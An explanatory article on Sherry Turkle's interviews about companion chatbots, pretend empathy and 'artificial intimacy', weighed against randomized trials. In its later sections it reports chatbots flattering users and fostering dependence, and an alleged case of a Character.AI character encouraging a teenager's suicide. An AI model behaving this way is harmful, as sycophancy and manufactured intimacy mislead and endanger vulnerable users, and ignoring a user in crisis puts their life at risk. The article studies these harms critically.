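# Sherry Turkle's interviews on artificial intimacy, 2023–2025

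## Who is Sherry Turkle, and where did she speak about chatbots between 2023 and 2025?

Sherry Turkle is an American sociologist and psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the founding director of the MIT Initiative on Technology and Self. She has studied how people relate to computers since the 1970s. Between 2023 and 2025, radio hosts, podcasters and newspaper reporters interviewed her about chatbots that people use as friends, lovers or therapists. She argued that these programs only simulate care, and that people who get used to the simulation start to expect less of one another. Much of this view grew out of work she did long before chatbots could keep up a conversation.

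Turkle published *The Second Self* in 1984, when computers were just arriving in homes and schools. She sat with children as they played early electronic games and listened to them argue about whether a toy that beat them at tic-tac-toe had cheated, and whether something that can cheat must be alive. She also talked to hobbyists and programmers, and was more interested in what people came to believe about their own minds while using computers than in what the machines could do. In a review on Turkle's website for her 2026 book, *Artificial Intimacy*, James Gleick traces the new book's themes back to *The Second Self*.

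In the late 1990s, toys began to appear that needed care from their owners. A Tamagotchi was an egg-shaped gadget with a digital creature that sickened if its owner didn't feed it or clean up after it. A Furby was a furry, owl-like robot that seemed to learn English from the child who played with it. Paro, a robot shaped like a baby harp seal, responded to voices and stroking, and some nursing homes gave it to residents for company. Turkle studied children and old people with these machines and noticed that looking after one was enough to make people attached to it. They often felt that it cared about them in return. Children who had to say whether a Furby was alive tended to settle on "alive enough", meaning enough to be a companion. Turkle was still using that phrase in 2025.

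The first half of *Alone Together* (2011) is about the robots, and the second half is about phones and social networks. Turkle repeated its subtitle, *Why We Expect More from Technology and Less from Each Other*, almost word for word at a conference covered in Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends* (2023): "We have come to expect more from technology and less from each other". In *Reclaiming Conversation* (2015), she argued that people learn empathy by talking face to face, and that texting lets them avoid those conversations. In *Making The Case For Face To Face* (2015), an interview with the American public radio network NPR, she was already discussing talking machines such as Hello Barbie, a doll that held conversations with children. She called what it offered "robotic companionship".

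### The terms, and what generative AI changed

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI program that its makers offer as a friend, partner, coach or therapist. Examples include Replika, which advertises itself as an "AI companion who cares", and the characters on the platform Character.AI.

Among the earlier toys, Furby had a small fixed vocabulary, and human writers scripted Hello Barbie's lines in advance. A chatbot that runs on a large language model (a system trained on huge quantities of text to produce a plausible continuation) composes each reply in response to what the user has just typed. It can therefore bring up the user's marriage or a bad day at work, and it can tell the user that it loves them. Manoush Zomorodi, the NPR host who interviewed Turkle in 2024, tried chatbots acting as a life coach, a fitness coach, a "bestie" and a psychologist for her reporting, and said that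 generative AI made the responses feel very real.

Turkle emphasizes the chatbot's voice. In June 2024, she demonstrated ChatGPT to former classmates at a Harvard/Radcliffe reunion, shortly after OpenAI had released a version that speaks aloud. Most of them had never seen the program. She recalls in *Reclaiming Conversation in the Age of AI*, her preface to the tenth-anniversary edition of her 2015 book, that the voice caught in a way that sounded like concern and paused for emphasis.

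Artificial intimacy is Turkle's name for the bonds people form with machines that say they care about or love them. In NPR's *A tech CEO and a psychologist weigh in on AI chatbots*, she defines it as technologies that go beyond claiming to be intelligent and say "I love you" and "Take care of me". Tamagotchis made the second demand too, but without words. All uses of the term here involve the bond, but Turkle applies it rather loosely, sometimes to what the programs offer and sometimes to the programs themselves, as when she speaks of a man's "artificial intimacy avatar". The preface calls it "our new AI", a play on the initials, and the publisher's description of Turkle's *Artificial Intimacy* extends it to a whole culture of chatbots.

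Turkle uses "pretend empathy" to mean a program's performance of understanding and care that it does not feel. "There is nobody home", she told Zomorodi. *Artificial Intimacy* (2023), the abstract of a lecture Turkle gave at Harvard, explains that the programs have not lived a human life, so they cannot put themselves in the place of someone who describes a loss or a love to them. Pretend empathy does not require that anyone is fooled. Turkle said in a talk at Harvard Law School in March 2024, reported in Harvard Gazette's *Lifting a few with my chatbot* (2024), that many people find it fairly satisfying even though they know it is not authentic. Her worry is therefore harder to answer than a complaint about deception, because a label reading "you are talking to a machine" would add nothing to what these people already know.

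### How she gathers her material

Turkle does her research by interviewing people. In a clip from NPR's *TED Radio Hour* that MIT News posted without a date, she told Zomorodi that her results came from her method, "which was just to listen to people". She said that the culture had met something uncanny and that she had tried to address the disorientation people felt. Her recent research covers chatbots that present themselves as anything from therapists to lovers.

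One case from this research comes up repeatedly. A man in a stable marriage, whose wife is busy with work and children, texts with an avatar in the form of a young woman. The avatar expresses sexual interest in him, but he mostly gets agreement and appreciation from it. He told Turkle he felt affirmed, completely accepted, and free to say things he would not say to other people.

Listening of this kind is a good way to learn what an attachment is like for the person who has it, including details a questionnaire would miss, but it can't reliably show how common the attachment is, or whether the chatbot changed the man's marriage or filled a gap that was already there. Turkle does sometimes speak about frequency. At Harvard Law School she said that the most common thing she hears in her research is "I'd rather text than talk". The *Gazette*'s report gives no figures for this, so it is best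 taken as an experienced listener's impression.

Turkle was still looking for people to interview in June 2025, when she posted on Bluesky inviting people who talk to AI to contact a group of MIT researchers studying its effects on work and family life (Turkle, 2025). The researchers especially wanted to hear from lawyers, doctors, IT professionals, and parents who use AI with their children, and they promised confidentiality. People who volunteer for such interviews may well be more involved with their chatbots than the average user. Little, Brown published the book on 29 September 2026, so in the interviews of 2023–2025 Turkle was describing research in progress.

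### One conversation, many broadcasts

A search for Turkle's interviews from these years returns many NPR results, but most of them reuse the network's 2024 recordings of her with Zomorodi rather than new interviews.

These first went out on 2 July 2024 in *Body Electric*, Zomorodi's podcast series on what technology does to human bodies. The 26-minute episode, NPR's *If a bot relationship FEELS real, should we care that it's not?* (2024), is about whether it matters that these relationships are not "real" if they relieve stress and make people feel better. On 9 July, NPR also released the episode in the feed of its better-known programme *TED Radio Hour*. The same day, A Martínez, host of the news programme *Morning Edition*, interviewed Zomorodi about the episode. Turkle was heard only in short recorded extracts that Zomorodi played. Connecticut Public (2024) has the transcript.

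The two releases of 9 July are easy to confuse, and Turkle's own website mixes them up. It lists the broadcast as *TED Radio Hour*, but the transcript beneath the heading is of her interview with NPR's Martínez. The post is also dated 9 June, more than three weeks before the episode was available.

NPR's *How our relationships are changing in the age of "artificial intimacy"* (2024), a 50-minute episode of *TED Radio Hour*, came out on 2 August. In the programme note, NPR promises "an even deeper dive into that conversation", which could mean a longer cut of the same recording or another interview. Turkle appears in only part of the episode, as Zomorodi then talks to Artur Sychov, the founder of the virtual-reality company Somnium Space. On 7 September the science podcast *Short Wave* reran the *Body Electric* episode as NPR's *How AI Is Changing Our Relationships* (2024).

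The last reuse is the most likely to mislead. In July 2025 *TED Radio Hour* paired Turkle with Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, in a series called *Prophets of Technology*. Both interviews date from 2024, but NPR notes this only near the bottom of the accompanying article. The article opens with a Pew Research Center survey from June 2025, in which 58% of American adults under 30 said they had used ChatGPT, so a reader would naturally take Turkle's comments as a response to the state of things in mid-2025. The married man also reappears, with some of the same compliments from his avatar ("You're absolutely right", "I really appreciate you") that *Morning Edition* listeners had heard a year earlier. The six broadcasts are therefore evidence of what Turkle thought in 2024, but they cannot show that she held to it under repeated questioning, or how she judged anything that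 happened in the following year.

### The appearances of 2025

Turkle made new comments on chatbots in the spring of 2025. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had remarked on how much it costs his company when users type "please" and "thank you" to ChatGPT, and Sopan Deb of *The New York Times* asked whether the courtesy was worth the expense. *AI and courtesy* (Coyne, 2025) dates Deb's article to 24 April. Turkle referred back to the Furby in her answer, and said that a chatbot people confide in and treat as important to them is "alive enough for us to show courtesy to". MIT News also quoted the remark. In the same conversation, she dismissed chatbots' signs of consciousness as "parlor tricks", as Al-Sibai reports in *Hot Take Argues Why You Should Say Please and Thank You*. "Alive enough" describes how users treat a chatbot, which on her account has no feelings.

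The next day, 25 April, she sat on a panel at Sessions 2025, a conference for clinical therapists run by the psychotherapist Esther Perel. Daniel Barcay hosted it for *Your Undivided Attention*, the podcast of the Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit. The other guest was Justin McLeod, the chief executive of the dating app Hinge. An edited version came out on 30 May as Center for Humane Technology's *People are Lonelier than Ever. Enter AI* (2025). Therapists have a professional interest in the claim that a program cannot do their job, so a warm reception there would be a weak test of her case. The panel is more useful because she had to talk directly to McLeod, who builds technology for a living.

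*Forbes* interviewed Turkle about AI and authenticity in the summer of 2025. The listing from MIT's school of humanities (MIT SHASS), *Artificial authenticity and the humblebrag industrial complex* (2025), is dated 27 July.

The table sets out these appearances in order of release. It is a selection, and all the outlets in it are American.

| Release date | Outlet | Host or interviewer | Format | Recording date |
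|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 July 2024 | NPR, *Body Electric* | Manoush Zomorodi | Podcast interview, 26 minutes | 2024 |
| 9 July 2024 | NPR, *TED Radio Hour* feed | Manoush Zomorodi | Repeat of the *Body Electric* episode | 2024 |
| 9 July 2024 | NPR, *Morning Edition*, on Connecticut Public | A Martínez, with Zomorodi | Radio news segment with extracts | 2024 |
| 2 August 2024 | NPR, *TED Radio Hour* | Manoush Zomorodi | Longer version, 50 minutes with a second guest | 2024 |
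| 7 September 2024 | NPR, *Short Wave* | Manoush Zomorodi | Repeat of the *Body Electric* episode | 2024 |
| 24 April 2025 | *The New York Times* | Sopan Deb | Comment in a newspaper article | Not stated |
| 30 May 2025 | Center for Humane Technology, *Your Undivided Attention* | Daniel Barcay | Conference panel with Justin McLeod, edited | 25 April 2025 |
| July 2025 | NPR, *TED Radio Hour* | Manoush Zomorodi | Reused interview, paired with Mustafa Suleyman | 2024 |
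| By 27 July 2025 | *Forbes* | Not stated | Press interview | Not stated |

The table excludes an undated MIT News clip from CNN in which Turkle says that "there is no intimacy without vulnerability". The same words appear in Holcombe's *Tech bros say AI may become your friend*, a CNN story from May 2026, which is outside the period covered here. Holcombe notes that she received part of the quotation by email, whereas the MIT clip attributes all of it to an interview.

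All the dated records from 2023 are of talks. Turkle gave the lecture with the abstract about pretend empathy at Harvard on 30 November, and in December the *Gazette* reported on her keynote at a Harvard conference on AI and democracy. These may be the same speech, since 30 November was a Thursday and the keynote was also on a Thursday, according to the *Gazette*. Either way, Turkle was using both of her key terms publicly at least seven months before Zomorodi's first episode. She continued to give talks alongside the interviews, speaking at Harvard Law School in March 2024 and, in April 2025, at an MIT Media Lab symposium on whether designers can make AI that helps people flourish. She could make her case without interruption in the talks, so they often give a fuller version of points that the broadcasts cut to a sentence or two.

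## What argument does she repeat from one interview to the next?

Turkle made much the same argument wherever she spoke about chatbots in these years. She never numbered its steps, and a short broadcast might carry only two or three of them, but the full version goes like this:

1. People respond to anything that talks to them as if it were someone.
2. A chatbot has no body, no life and no stake in the conversation, so its empathy is a performance.
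3. It affirms its users and asks nothing of them.
4. Empathy grows out of vulnerability and friction, and a relationship with a chatbot has neither.
5. People who get used to such relationships start to judge one another by what the machine offers.

### The married man

The man with the avatar is her most detailed example. He told her that he respected his wife but that they had lost their sexual and romantic spark, according to NPR's written account of the interview. Turkle says he felt as if "a little flame has gone out of his life". Most of the avatar's messages back up his ideas and soothe his anxieties. In NPR's broadcast, Turkle's examples include "you're a great guy" and "you're not being appreciated". The second remark also takes his side against someone, presumably his wife.

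He also confesses thoughts and feelings he is ashamed to tell other people. Turkle likens what he gets in return to "positive regard", the psychologists' term for warm and complete acceptance, and calls it a kind of mother love. The comparison partly weakens her argument, because Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who made the idea famous, wanted therapists to offer their clients this acceptance, so it can hardly be harmful in itself. But Rogers also insisted that the therapist be genuine, and on Turkle's account a chatbot can't be.

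Turkle thinks the harm comes from the lack of vulnerability. The man isn't vulnerable when he confesses a shameful thought to the avatar, because it can't think less of him, feel hurt, or decide to leave him. His wife could do all three, and if he told her that the flame had gone out, he would have to hear her answer and might find out that she had noticed too. People who seek relationships without this risk forget that "vulnerability is really where empathy is born", as NPR quotes Turkle. The man may well be happier, as Zomorodi suggested to her, but on this view he is getting no practice at dealing with another person.

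The story comes only from him, by way of Turkle, and nobody hears from his wife.

### Responding to a machine as if it were someone

Turkle's argument starts from something she has observed for decades. People treat any technology that talks to them as a person, "no matter how dumb" it is, she told Zomorodi. Her preface to the new edition of *Reclaiming Conversation* gives an example from the reunion where she demonstrated ChatGPT. She told the program that the event was hard for her, because her class had lost 71 members in five years, and that she hadn't slept the night before. A resonant male voice answered that this was very hard and that she should take care of herself. Turkle had been talking to the program for several days and thought she was prepared for its charms, but the reply still took her aback. She spent the rest of her talk arguing that chatbots cannot know us or hear us.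 In the days that followed, her classmates asked her to help them put it on their phones.

The classmates may just have wanted a clever new program, so the story is better evidence of her reaction than of theirs. At least in her case, decades of expertise did not offer much protection.

She also wrote an opinion article with Pat Pataranutaporn, a technologist at MIT, about users who insist that a chatbot is "just a program" and then let that awareness slip. One of their examples is Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide in 2024. They write that he lost track of the fact that his Character.AI companion did not exist, despite a notice above the chat that everything the characters said was made up. They must have inferred this from what he left behind.

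Turkle's older research supports only part of this. "We nurture what we love, but we love what we nurture", she writes in the preface, and owners did grow attached to their Tamagotchis because the toys needed food and attention. The married man's avatar, as she describes it, needs nothing from him. His attachment must come from something else, probably the attention he receives. Her broader finding from the toys still applies, which is that people readily form attachments to machines that behave socially.

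### What she means by empathy

Turkle's claim that a chatbot's empathy is a performance depends on how she defines empathy. In the preface, she writes that to empathize is to put yourself in another person's place, care that you are there, and commit to staying. A program that predicts the next word does none of this, however apt its replies. Someone who defines empathy as recognizing a person's feelings and responding fittingly could call the same program empathic without getting any fact wrong.

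Turkle objects to calling chatbots empathic. She compares this looser usage to the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed for machine intelligence, which a machine passes by fooling someone into thinking it is a person. In her view, judging intelligence by performance left out the body and the social world, and people are now downgrading empathy in the same way.

Her definition is hard for humans to meet too. She adds that you "can't get bored or turn away", but friends do get bored, and therapists end their sessions on time. It is easier to defend the weaker point that a bored friend still has a life that includes the other person, and would mind if something terrible happened to that person.

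Turkle repeatedly argues that chatbots don't care what happens to the people who use them. In her keynote at the Harvard conference on AI and democracy, which the Harvard Gazette reported in December 2023, she said it makes no difference to chatbots whether a user leaves the conversation to cook or to attempt suicide: "it's all the same to them". She repeats the point in the 2025 preface, where she writes that "the chatbot doesn't care if you cook dinner or commit suicide". Her claim is about what the program feels, not what it does. If a company made its chatbot answer any mention of suicide with a helpline number, her claim would still be true, because the program still wouldn't care what happened to the user. The claim therefore can't be used to judge how dangerous a particular chatbot is to a person in crisis.

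In *Wired in a conversation* (2024), an interview with MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, Turkle describes trying the chatbot Replika during the pandemic. A *New York Times* reporter had told her that it was fabulous and that everyone was using it because they were lonely and there weren't enough therapists. Turkle was feeling mortal and fragile, so she went to Replika to talk about it, and immediately found the situation absurd. The program had no experience of fearing that you might lose the chance to say goodbye to the people you love. Many of her interviewees felt comforted by similar programs, so evidently the lack of a human life behind the words doesn't trouble everyone.

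In the fall of 2023, Turkle argued to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, that a machine would have no standing as a psychotherapist. Schmidt replied that it would have every paper on anxiety at its disposal, along with everything the greatest therapists had ever said about depression, and would always be better than any individual. They disagree about what therapy is. Schmidt has a point if a therapist mainly supplies information, but more information won't help patients if they change through "the nurturing of a relationship", as the Harvard Gazette reported Turkle saying at Harvard Law School. Evidence about which patients get better could help settle this dispute, though not the question of how to define empathy.

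### Friction and vulnerability

Turkle's wording on the missing life and the missing friction barely changed over two years:

| Date and occasion | On the missing life | On the missing friction |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, keynote in the Harvard Gazette | "They don't have bodies and they don't fear illness and death" | "no friction, no second-guessing, no ambivalence" |
| April 2024, interview in The Tech | "so clearly the wrong interlocutor for a human moment of crisis" | "their desire to have a friction-free life" |
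| July 2024, radio segment on NPR | "nobody home" (in Zomorodi's paraphrase) | "friction and pushback and vulnerability" |
| 2025, preface by Turkle | "It has no life in which you play a part" | "uncertainty, friction, ambivalence, pushback" |

Turkle uses some of the same phrases in the preface and the keynote, including the complaint that we are "so much further along this path of being satisfied with less". The repetition is good evidence that she held a settled view, but not that the view is correct. In April 2025 she was still making the point that a bot has no inner life. Barcay writes in *Intimacy in the Age of AI*, his note on the panel he hosted, that she reminded the therapists at Perel's conference of this several times.

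Turkle also observes that chatbots affirm people and ask little of them, which her interviewees present as the attraction. They told her that people disappoint you, judge you and abandon you, and that a chatbot is "a sure thing". One man talks to a chatbot about his struggle with addiction because he knows it won't judge him. These observations describe chatbots as companies had built them. If a company sold a chatbot that argued with its users, the complaint about missing friction would be much weaker, though that chatbot would feel no more than the existing ones.

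The fourth step is harder to classify, because Turkle makes two different claims about vulnerability. In the remark to CNN that MIT News quotes, she says that intimacy requires vulnerability and that AI offers "connection without vulnerability". By this definition, a relationship in which nothing is at risk isn't intimate. Her other claim, that empathy is born in vulnerability, is about how people acquire an ability, and she could be wrong about that. People might also learn empathy from novels, or from parents who made them feel entirely safe. Someone who accepts her definition of intimacy could still doubt that an hour with a chatbot makes anyone less empathic.

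In the interview with *The Tech*, Turkle says that friends who talk face to face can say that a remark hurt and ask what the other person meant by it. They disagree, and they learn from it. People who text tend to avoid such moments, and when things get difficult "they just ghost you". Both people texting can empathize, so her worry about people avoiding friction doesn't depend on whether machines can feel. The worry is also older than companion chatbots. She made it the subject of a book in 2015 and has since extended it to them.

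### What people come to expect of each other

The last step in Turkle's argument is a prediction about cause and effect. She doubts that people can enjoy pretend empathy from a chatbot and still expect real empathy from their friends, and most of the alarm in her argument comes from this doubt. She told Zomorodi that we "dumb down or dehumanize" our sense of what relationships should be because we measure them by what machines can give us. Her website's description of her 2026 book restates the claim: we begin to think that "pretend empathy is empathy enough".

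By July 2024, Turkle had interviewed hundreds of people about chatbots, NPR reported. One of them told her that the friction of human relationships was "just too much stress". Using a chatbot may have led this person to find people stressful, or they may have already found people stressful and turned to a chatbot for that reason. Interviews can suggest the first explanation but can't rule out the second. To tell which is true, a researcher would have to follow people from before they started using a chatbot and compare them with similar people who never did.

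Turkle's history lends some support to the second explanation. In the preface, she writes that people in the 2010s fled vulnerability by turning from talk to text, and that they now take even less risk by talking to machines. In this account, people already wished to avoid one another, and chatbots satisfied that wish. Chatbots may well strengthen it, as she believes, but it is unclear how much they add to a change that was already under way.

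Another of her interviewees uses ChatGPT to write all her love letters and is sure that its letters are better than her own and closer to how she really feels. Turkle told Zomorodi that she found this very moving. She is much less sympathetic in the preface, where she discusses such letters in general. She says that a love letter should affect the person who receives it, but that writing one is also a chance to reflect on one's deepest feelings, and that editing a machine's draft is "another thing altogether".

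The woman's case doesn't fit the five steps neatly. She loves a human being, and nothing in Turkle's account suggests that she wants ChatGPT to care about her. If Turkle is right, the woman gives up the effort of finding out what she feels. Her own report suggests otherwise, since she recognizes her feelings in ChatGPT's words. But she may have come to feel that way only when she read those words, and neither she nor Turkle can easily check.

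### The same case before live audiences

Turkle had made this case to Harvard audiences several times before NPR broadcast it, most recently at the reunion in June 2024. In a talk on loneliness and therapy at Harvard Law School on 20 March 2024, she called the turn to chatbots "the greatest assault on empathy" she had ever seen, and said that their makers use simulated empathy to keep people engaged. She said large healthcare companies were considering chatbots as the first option for patients, partly because there are too few human therapists.

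Turkle went further in a keynote reported in December 2023 than in any of the NPR interviews. She warned experts from government, universities and business that companion chatbots could erode democratic values as well as people's emotional capacities. She argued that democracy depends on friction, because citizens have to listen to people they disagree with, and that someone who has grown used to a companion that always agrees will be worse at listening.

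The *Gazette* gives this warning about chatbots mostly in paraphrase. The words it quotes from her on democracy are about social media companies, which found that they could keep people at their screens by making them angry and then keeping them "with their own kind". A companion chatbot instead soothes its user in private. The two could still do similar damage if both left people out of practice at hearing other opinions. But Turkle can only get from the married man to a weaker democracy by assuming that he becomes less patient with his wife, then with strangers who vote differently, and that enough people change in the same way to affect public life. In the *Gazette*'s report, she offered the conference no evidence about chatbot users for any of these assumptions.

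## What did interviewers put to her, and do her replies hold?

Manoush Zomorodi asked most of the hard questions. In the July 2024 episode of *Body Electric*, she defended chatbots several times but seldom challenged Turkle's answers.

### The happier husband

Zomorodi, playing devil's advocate, asked whether it would be a positive if the avatar's compliments left the married man less stressed and nicer to his family. Turkle agreed that it would. She told NPR that people do at first say things like "I'm nicer to my wife because I don't ask so much of her". But she objected that people in his position begin to measure human relationships by what a machine can give them.

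Turkle's concession that the man's mood and his conduct at home may both improve weakens her case, because the harm then has to lie in his standards, which are much harder to observe. A husband who asks less of an overworked wife may be showing consideration, or he may have given up on her. Turkle leans towards the second reading and could well be right. But if he had become short-tempered with his wife, that would have fitted her theory too, because he would have lost patience with friction. It is hard to see what he could do at home that would count against the theory. A better test would be whether he enjoys his wife's company less than he used to.

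Zomorodi then compared the arrangement to an old male fantasy of having a wife who runs the household and a lover who doesn't ask for much. Turkle answered that the avatar also teaches the man that a relationship needn't involve pushback. Her reply holds, because even an undemanding human lover can get bored or contact his wife.

She was less convincing about stress. She said people need the stress of dealing with one another because it keeps them in "our real human relationships". They surely need some of it, but she didn't say how much, and the answer can't be the same for a dull marriage and a frightening one.

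### If it works, does it matter that it isn't real?

Researchers were already studying programs that help people talk through their problems, take their medication or stop smoking. Zomorodi asked whether it matters that such a program isn't real if its users live longer and healthier lives. Turkle said she uses two guided meditation apps, to sleep and to calm down. She also accepts some programs modelled on cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a therapist helps patients change habits of thought. She gave the example of a program that helps someone who has lost a job to see the situation differently. "I'm not here to say that these programs should be stopped", she said, but she complained that people generalise too much from them.

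Her distinction makes sense, since a meditation app doesn't claim to love anyone. It is harder to apply to a general-purpose chatbot, because people can move from one use to the other. Pat Pataranutaporn, the MIT technologist who has written with Turkle, and his colleagues studied a Reddit forum called "My Boyfriend Is AI." According to KQED's *Our Chatbot Friends and Lovers (with Pat Pataranutaporn)*, posts about relationships that began by accident, for instance while someone was getting help with a draft, outnumbered posts about deliberate ones by nearly 60%. The forum's members are hardly typical users, but many of them started with the sort of program Turkle doesn't object to.

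She called the shortage of therapists "a profound question" but didn't answer it. For someone who can't get a therapist, the alternative to the chatbot may be no help at all.

Zomorodi's best evidence was a survey of students who used Replika, 3% of whom said that the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, questioned 1,006 adult students who had used Replika for over a month. They recruited them by email from a list of the app's users and gave each a $20 gift card. Thirty of the students wrote, without anyone having asked, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. (Zomorodi said the paper was in *Nature*, but Maples and colleagues published it in *NPJ Mental Health Research*.)

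Thirty people credited a program with their survival, and that deserves to be taken seriously, but the survey can't establish that they were right. Maples and colleagues' "Comparison Group" was the other 976 Replika users, so they had no similar students without the app. Nobody knows how many of the thirty would have survived anyway, or with help from a friend or a crisis line. The sample also leaves out everyone who gave up on Replika within a month. On the other hand, thirty may be an undercount, because the researchers didn't ask about suicide prevention and some students with the same experience may not have mentioned it.

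Replika has also changed since the students answered in late 2021. At that time, it referred anyone who used words associated with suicide to a crisis line, and it drew on a library of phrases that had started as scripts by clinical psychologists. A result from that version is weak evidence about a companion chatbot of 2024.

Turkle raised none of these points. The published transcript doesn't label the speakers, so it is unclear which of the two women remarks that "3% is a lot". Turkle said that she didn't want to shut the research down, and that there might be ways to present these programs that keep the benefit without having them pose as people. That may be possible, but one survey finding counts against it, since the thirty students were more likely than the others to see Replika as human-like. Seeing it that way may have been part of what helped them, or people in despair may be readier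 to see a person there.

The students' answers also fit poorly with her larger worry. Among the thirty, 37% said that Replika had stimulated their relationships with other people and 13% that it had displaced them. Among the rest, 23% said it had stimulated them, 8% said it had displaced them, and most mentioned neither.

### Would a therapist care?

On NPR's news podcast *Up First*, an interviewer asked Turkle whether chatbots are like sociopaths, who can also show concern they don't feel. Some people she has interviewed make a related objection, that their therapists don't care about them either. She rejects every comparison with human beings, because a therapist whose patient was in danger would call for help.

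This reply is stronger than an appeal to feelings because Turkle needn't show that therapists love their patients. Even a tired therapist who dislikes a patient has to act in an emergency. But a company could in principle connect its chatbot to someone who can call for help as a therapist would. Companies had made little progress on this. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* cites a study by Pichowicz and colleagues in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots responded adequately to a crisis.

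But a therapist can call for help only if the patient confides in them. Sophie Rottenberg died by suicide in February 2025 after confiding for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her mother recounts in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) that Rottenberg's human therapist didn't know she was suicidal. Her family learned of the conversations only months after her death. The case supports Turkle in that the chatbot alerted nobody close to Rottenberg. But it also shows why someone might choose a chatbot, since people who fear what a therapist will do may hide what the therapist needs to know. Turkle's reply doesn't address them.

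The *Up First* episode then covers the death of Sewell Setzer, the 14-year-old whose case Turkle and Pataranutaporn wrote about. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI. She alleges that he had a months-long emotional and sexual relationship with one of the platform's characters and that the character encouraged him to take his own life. In their last conversation, according to Garcia's account on CBS News, which KQED replays, the character asked him to come home to her. Garcia believes he thought he could enter the character's world by dying.

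These are a bereaved mother's allegations against a company, and a single death can't show how companion chatbots usually affect teenagers. But the case is relevant to Turkle's reply about therapists. If Garcia's account is accurate, the character kept playing a lover when almost any adult would have raised the alarm.

### Two technologists

Turkle is the only source here for Eric Schmidt's claim that a machine with all the literature would beat any one therapist. As she recalls in her *Preface to the 10th Anniversary edition of Reclaiming Conversation*, he went on to predict that people would have little need to talk to one another, which she found "stunning". In her reply she treats the view that individuals are worth less than an AI composite as "a central dogma of generative AI", but a conversation with one man is weak evidence for such a broad claim.

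Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, whom NPR paired with her in July 2025, makes a different case. He expects everyone to have a personal AI companion that may act as assistant, colleague, confidant, friend or partner. He praises Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, more for its manner than its knowledge. He told NPR that it has "a little bit of kindness and empathy" and doesn't judge people who ask a stupid question three times. In one of his examples, an AI would bring people together by organising a get-together for an elderly neighbour.

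Suleyman also said that "technology shapes us in return", which Turkle has argued since the 1980s, and he wants designers to think hard about the consequences. (The article discloses that Microsoft gives money to NPR.) Neither responds to the other in the programme, but they would probably have disagreed about whether it is good to escape judgement. Escaping it does no harm when the question is about a spreadsheet, but Turkle's interviewee with an addiction wanted to escape it over something much more serious, where a friend's disapproval might have done him good.

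### The prediction and the trials

In the *Body Electric* interview, Zomorodi remarked that there wasn't much research yet, but she never asked Turkle how she had chosen the hundreds of people she interviewed or what finding would change her mind. Several teams have since run randomised trials, which assign people to chatbots by chance, so differences between the groups are unlikely to reflect what people were like beforehand. These trials can test parts of Turkle's central prediction, that people who get used to pretend empathy will expect less of one another. The longest lasted about a month, which is a short time for someone's expectations of a marriage to change.

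MIT researchers, including Pataranutaporn, worked with OpenAI on the best-known trial. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks by text, neutral voice or engaging voice. They also varied whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in.

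That last result got closest to Turkle's fears, but it doesn't show that the chatbot caused the harm, because someone having a lonely month may talk to it more. Consistent with this, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), an observational study, found that people with less human support are more likely to seek companionship from a chatbot. Participants in the MIT trial were on average less lonely at the end than at the beginning, but all of them had a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

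It is also uncertain how many people this concerns. Pattie Maes, another of the MIT researchers, said in Center for Humane Technology's *Echo Chambers of One* that OpenAI's analysis of real conversations found very few people who talk to ChatGPT almost as a lover or closest friend. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults a broader question before a British trial reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. A third had turned to AI for company or emotional support at least once in the previous year, though only 4% did so daily.

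In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) had 183 participants spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships. The Replika group reported a stronger wish for company and support after one week and after two, but the difference was gone by the end. With fewer than 80 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a small effect, but a large one within three weeks looks unlikely.

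Participants who saw more human qualities in Replika also reported better effects on their interactions with family and friends, but a separate questionnaire on social health showed no such pattern. People may be poor judges of how a chatbot affects their relationships, which would weaken both the happy Reddit users' accounts and Turkle's interviews as evidence.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to the conditions Turkle describes. They adjusted the inner workings of a language model to make it more or less eager to form a relationship, then had each of 2,028 participants talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The relationship-seeking versions were initially rated 11 points more engaging than the cooler ones on a 100-point scale, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Yet their users were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month.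 Kirk and colleagues found "no discernible benefit to psychosocial health". If the married man resembles these participants, he will enjoy his avatar less over time and mind more about losing it. The trial gives little support to Zomorodi's hopeful version of his story, though it doesn't show that he would treat his wife any worse.

The closest test of Turkle's predictions is *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Some used a sycophantic AI, which agreed with them and supported their views, and others used a neutral one that laid out several perspectives. At the end, the sycophantic AI group rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group.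 The sycophantic AI group had not spent any less time with other people.

Ibrahim and colleagues also asked how well people felt understood. Participants in the neutral group rated other people 0.56 points higher than the AI, while those in the sycophantic group rated them only 0.13 points higher. The narrower this gap, the less satisfied participants were with human company. These results closely match Turkle's prediction to Zomorodi that people would measure each other by the machine. In a separate experiment with 592 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic AI made participants expect that a friend, relative or partner would take more effort to understand them.

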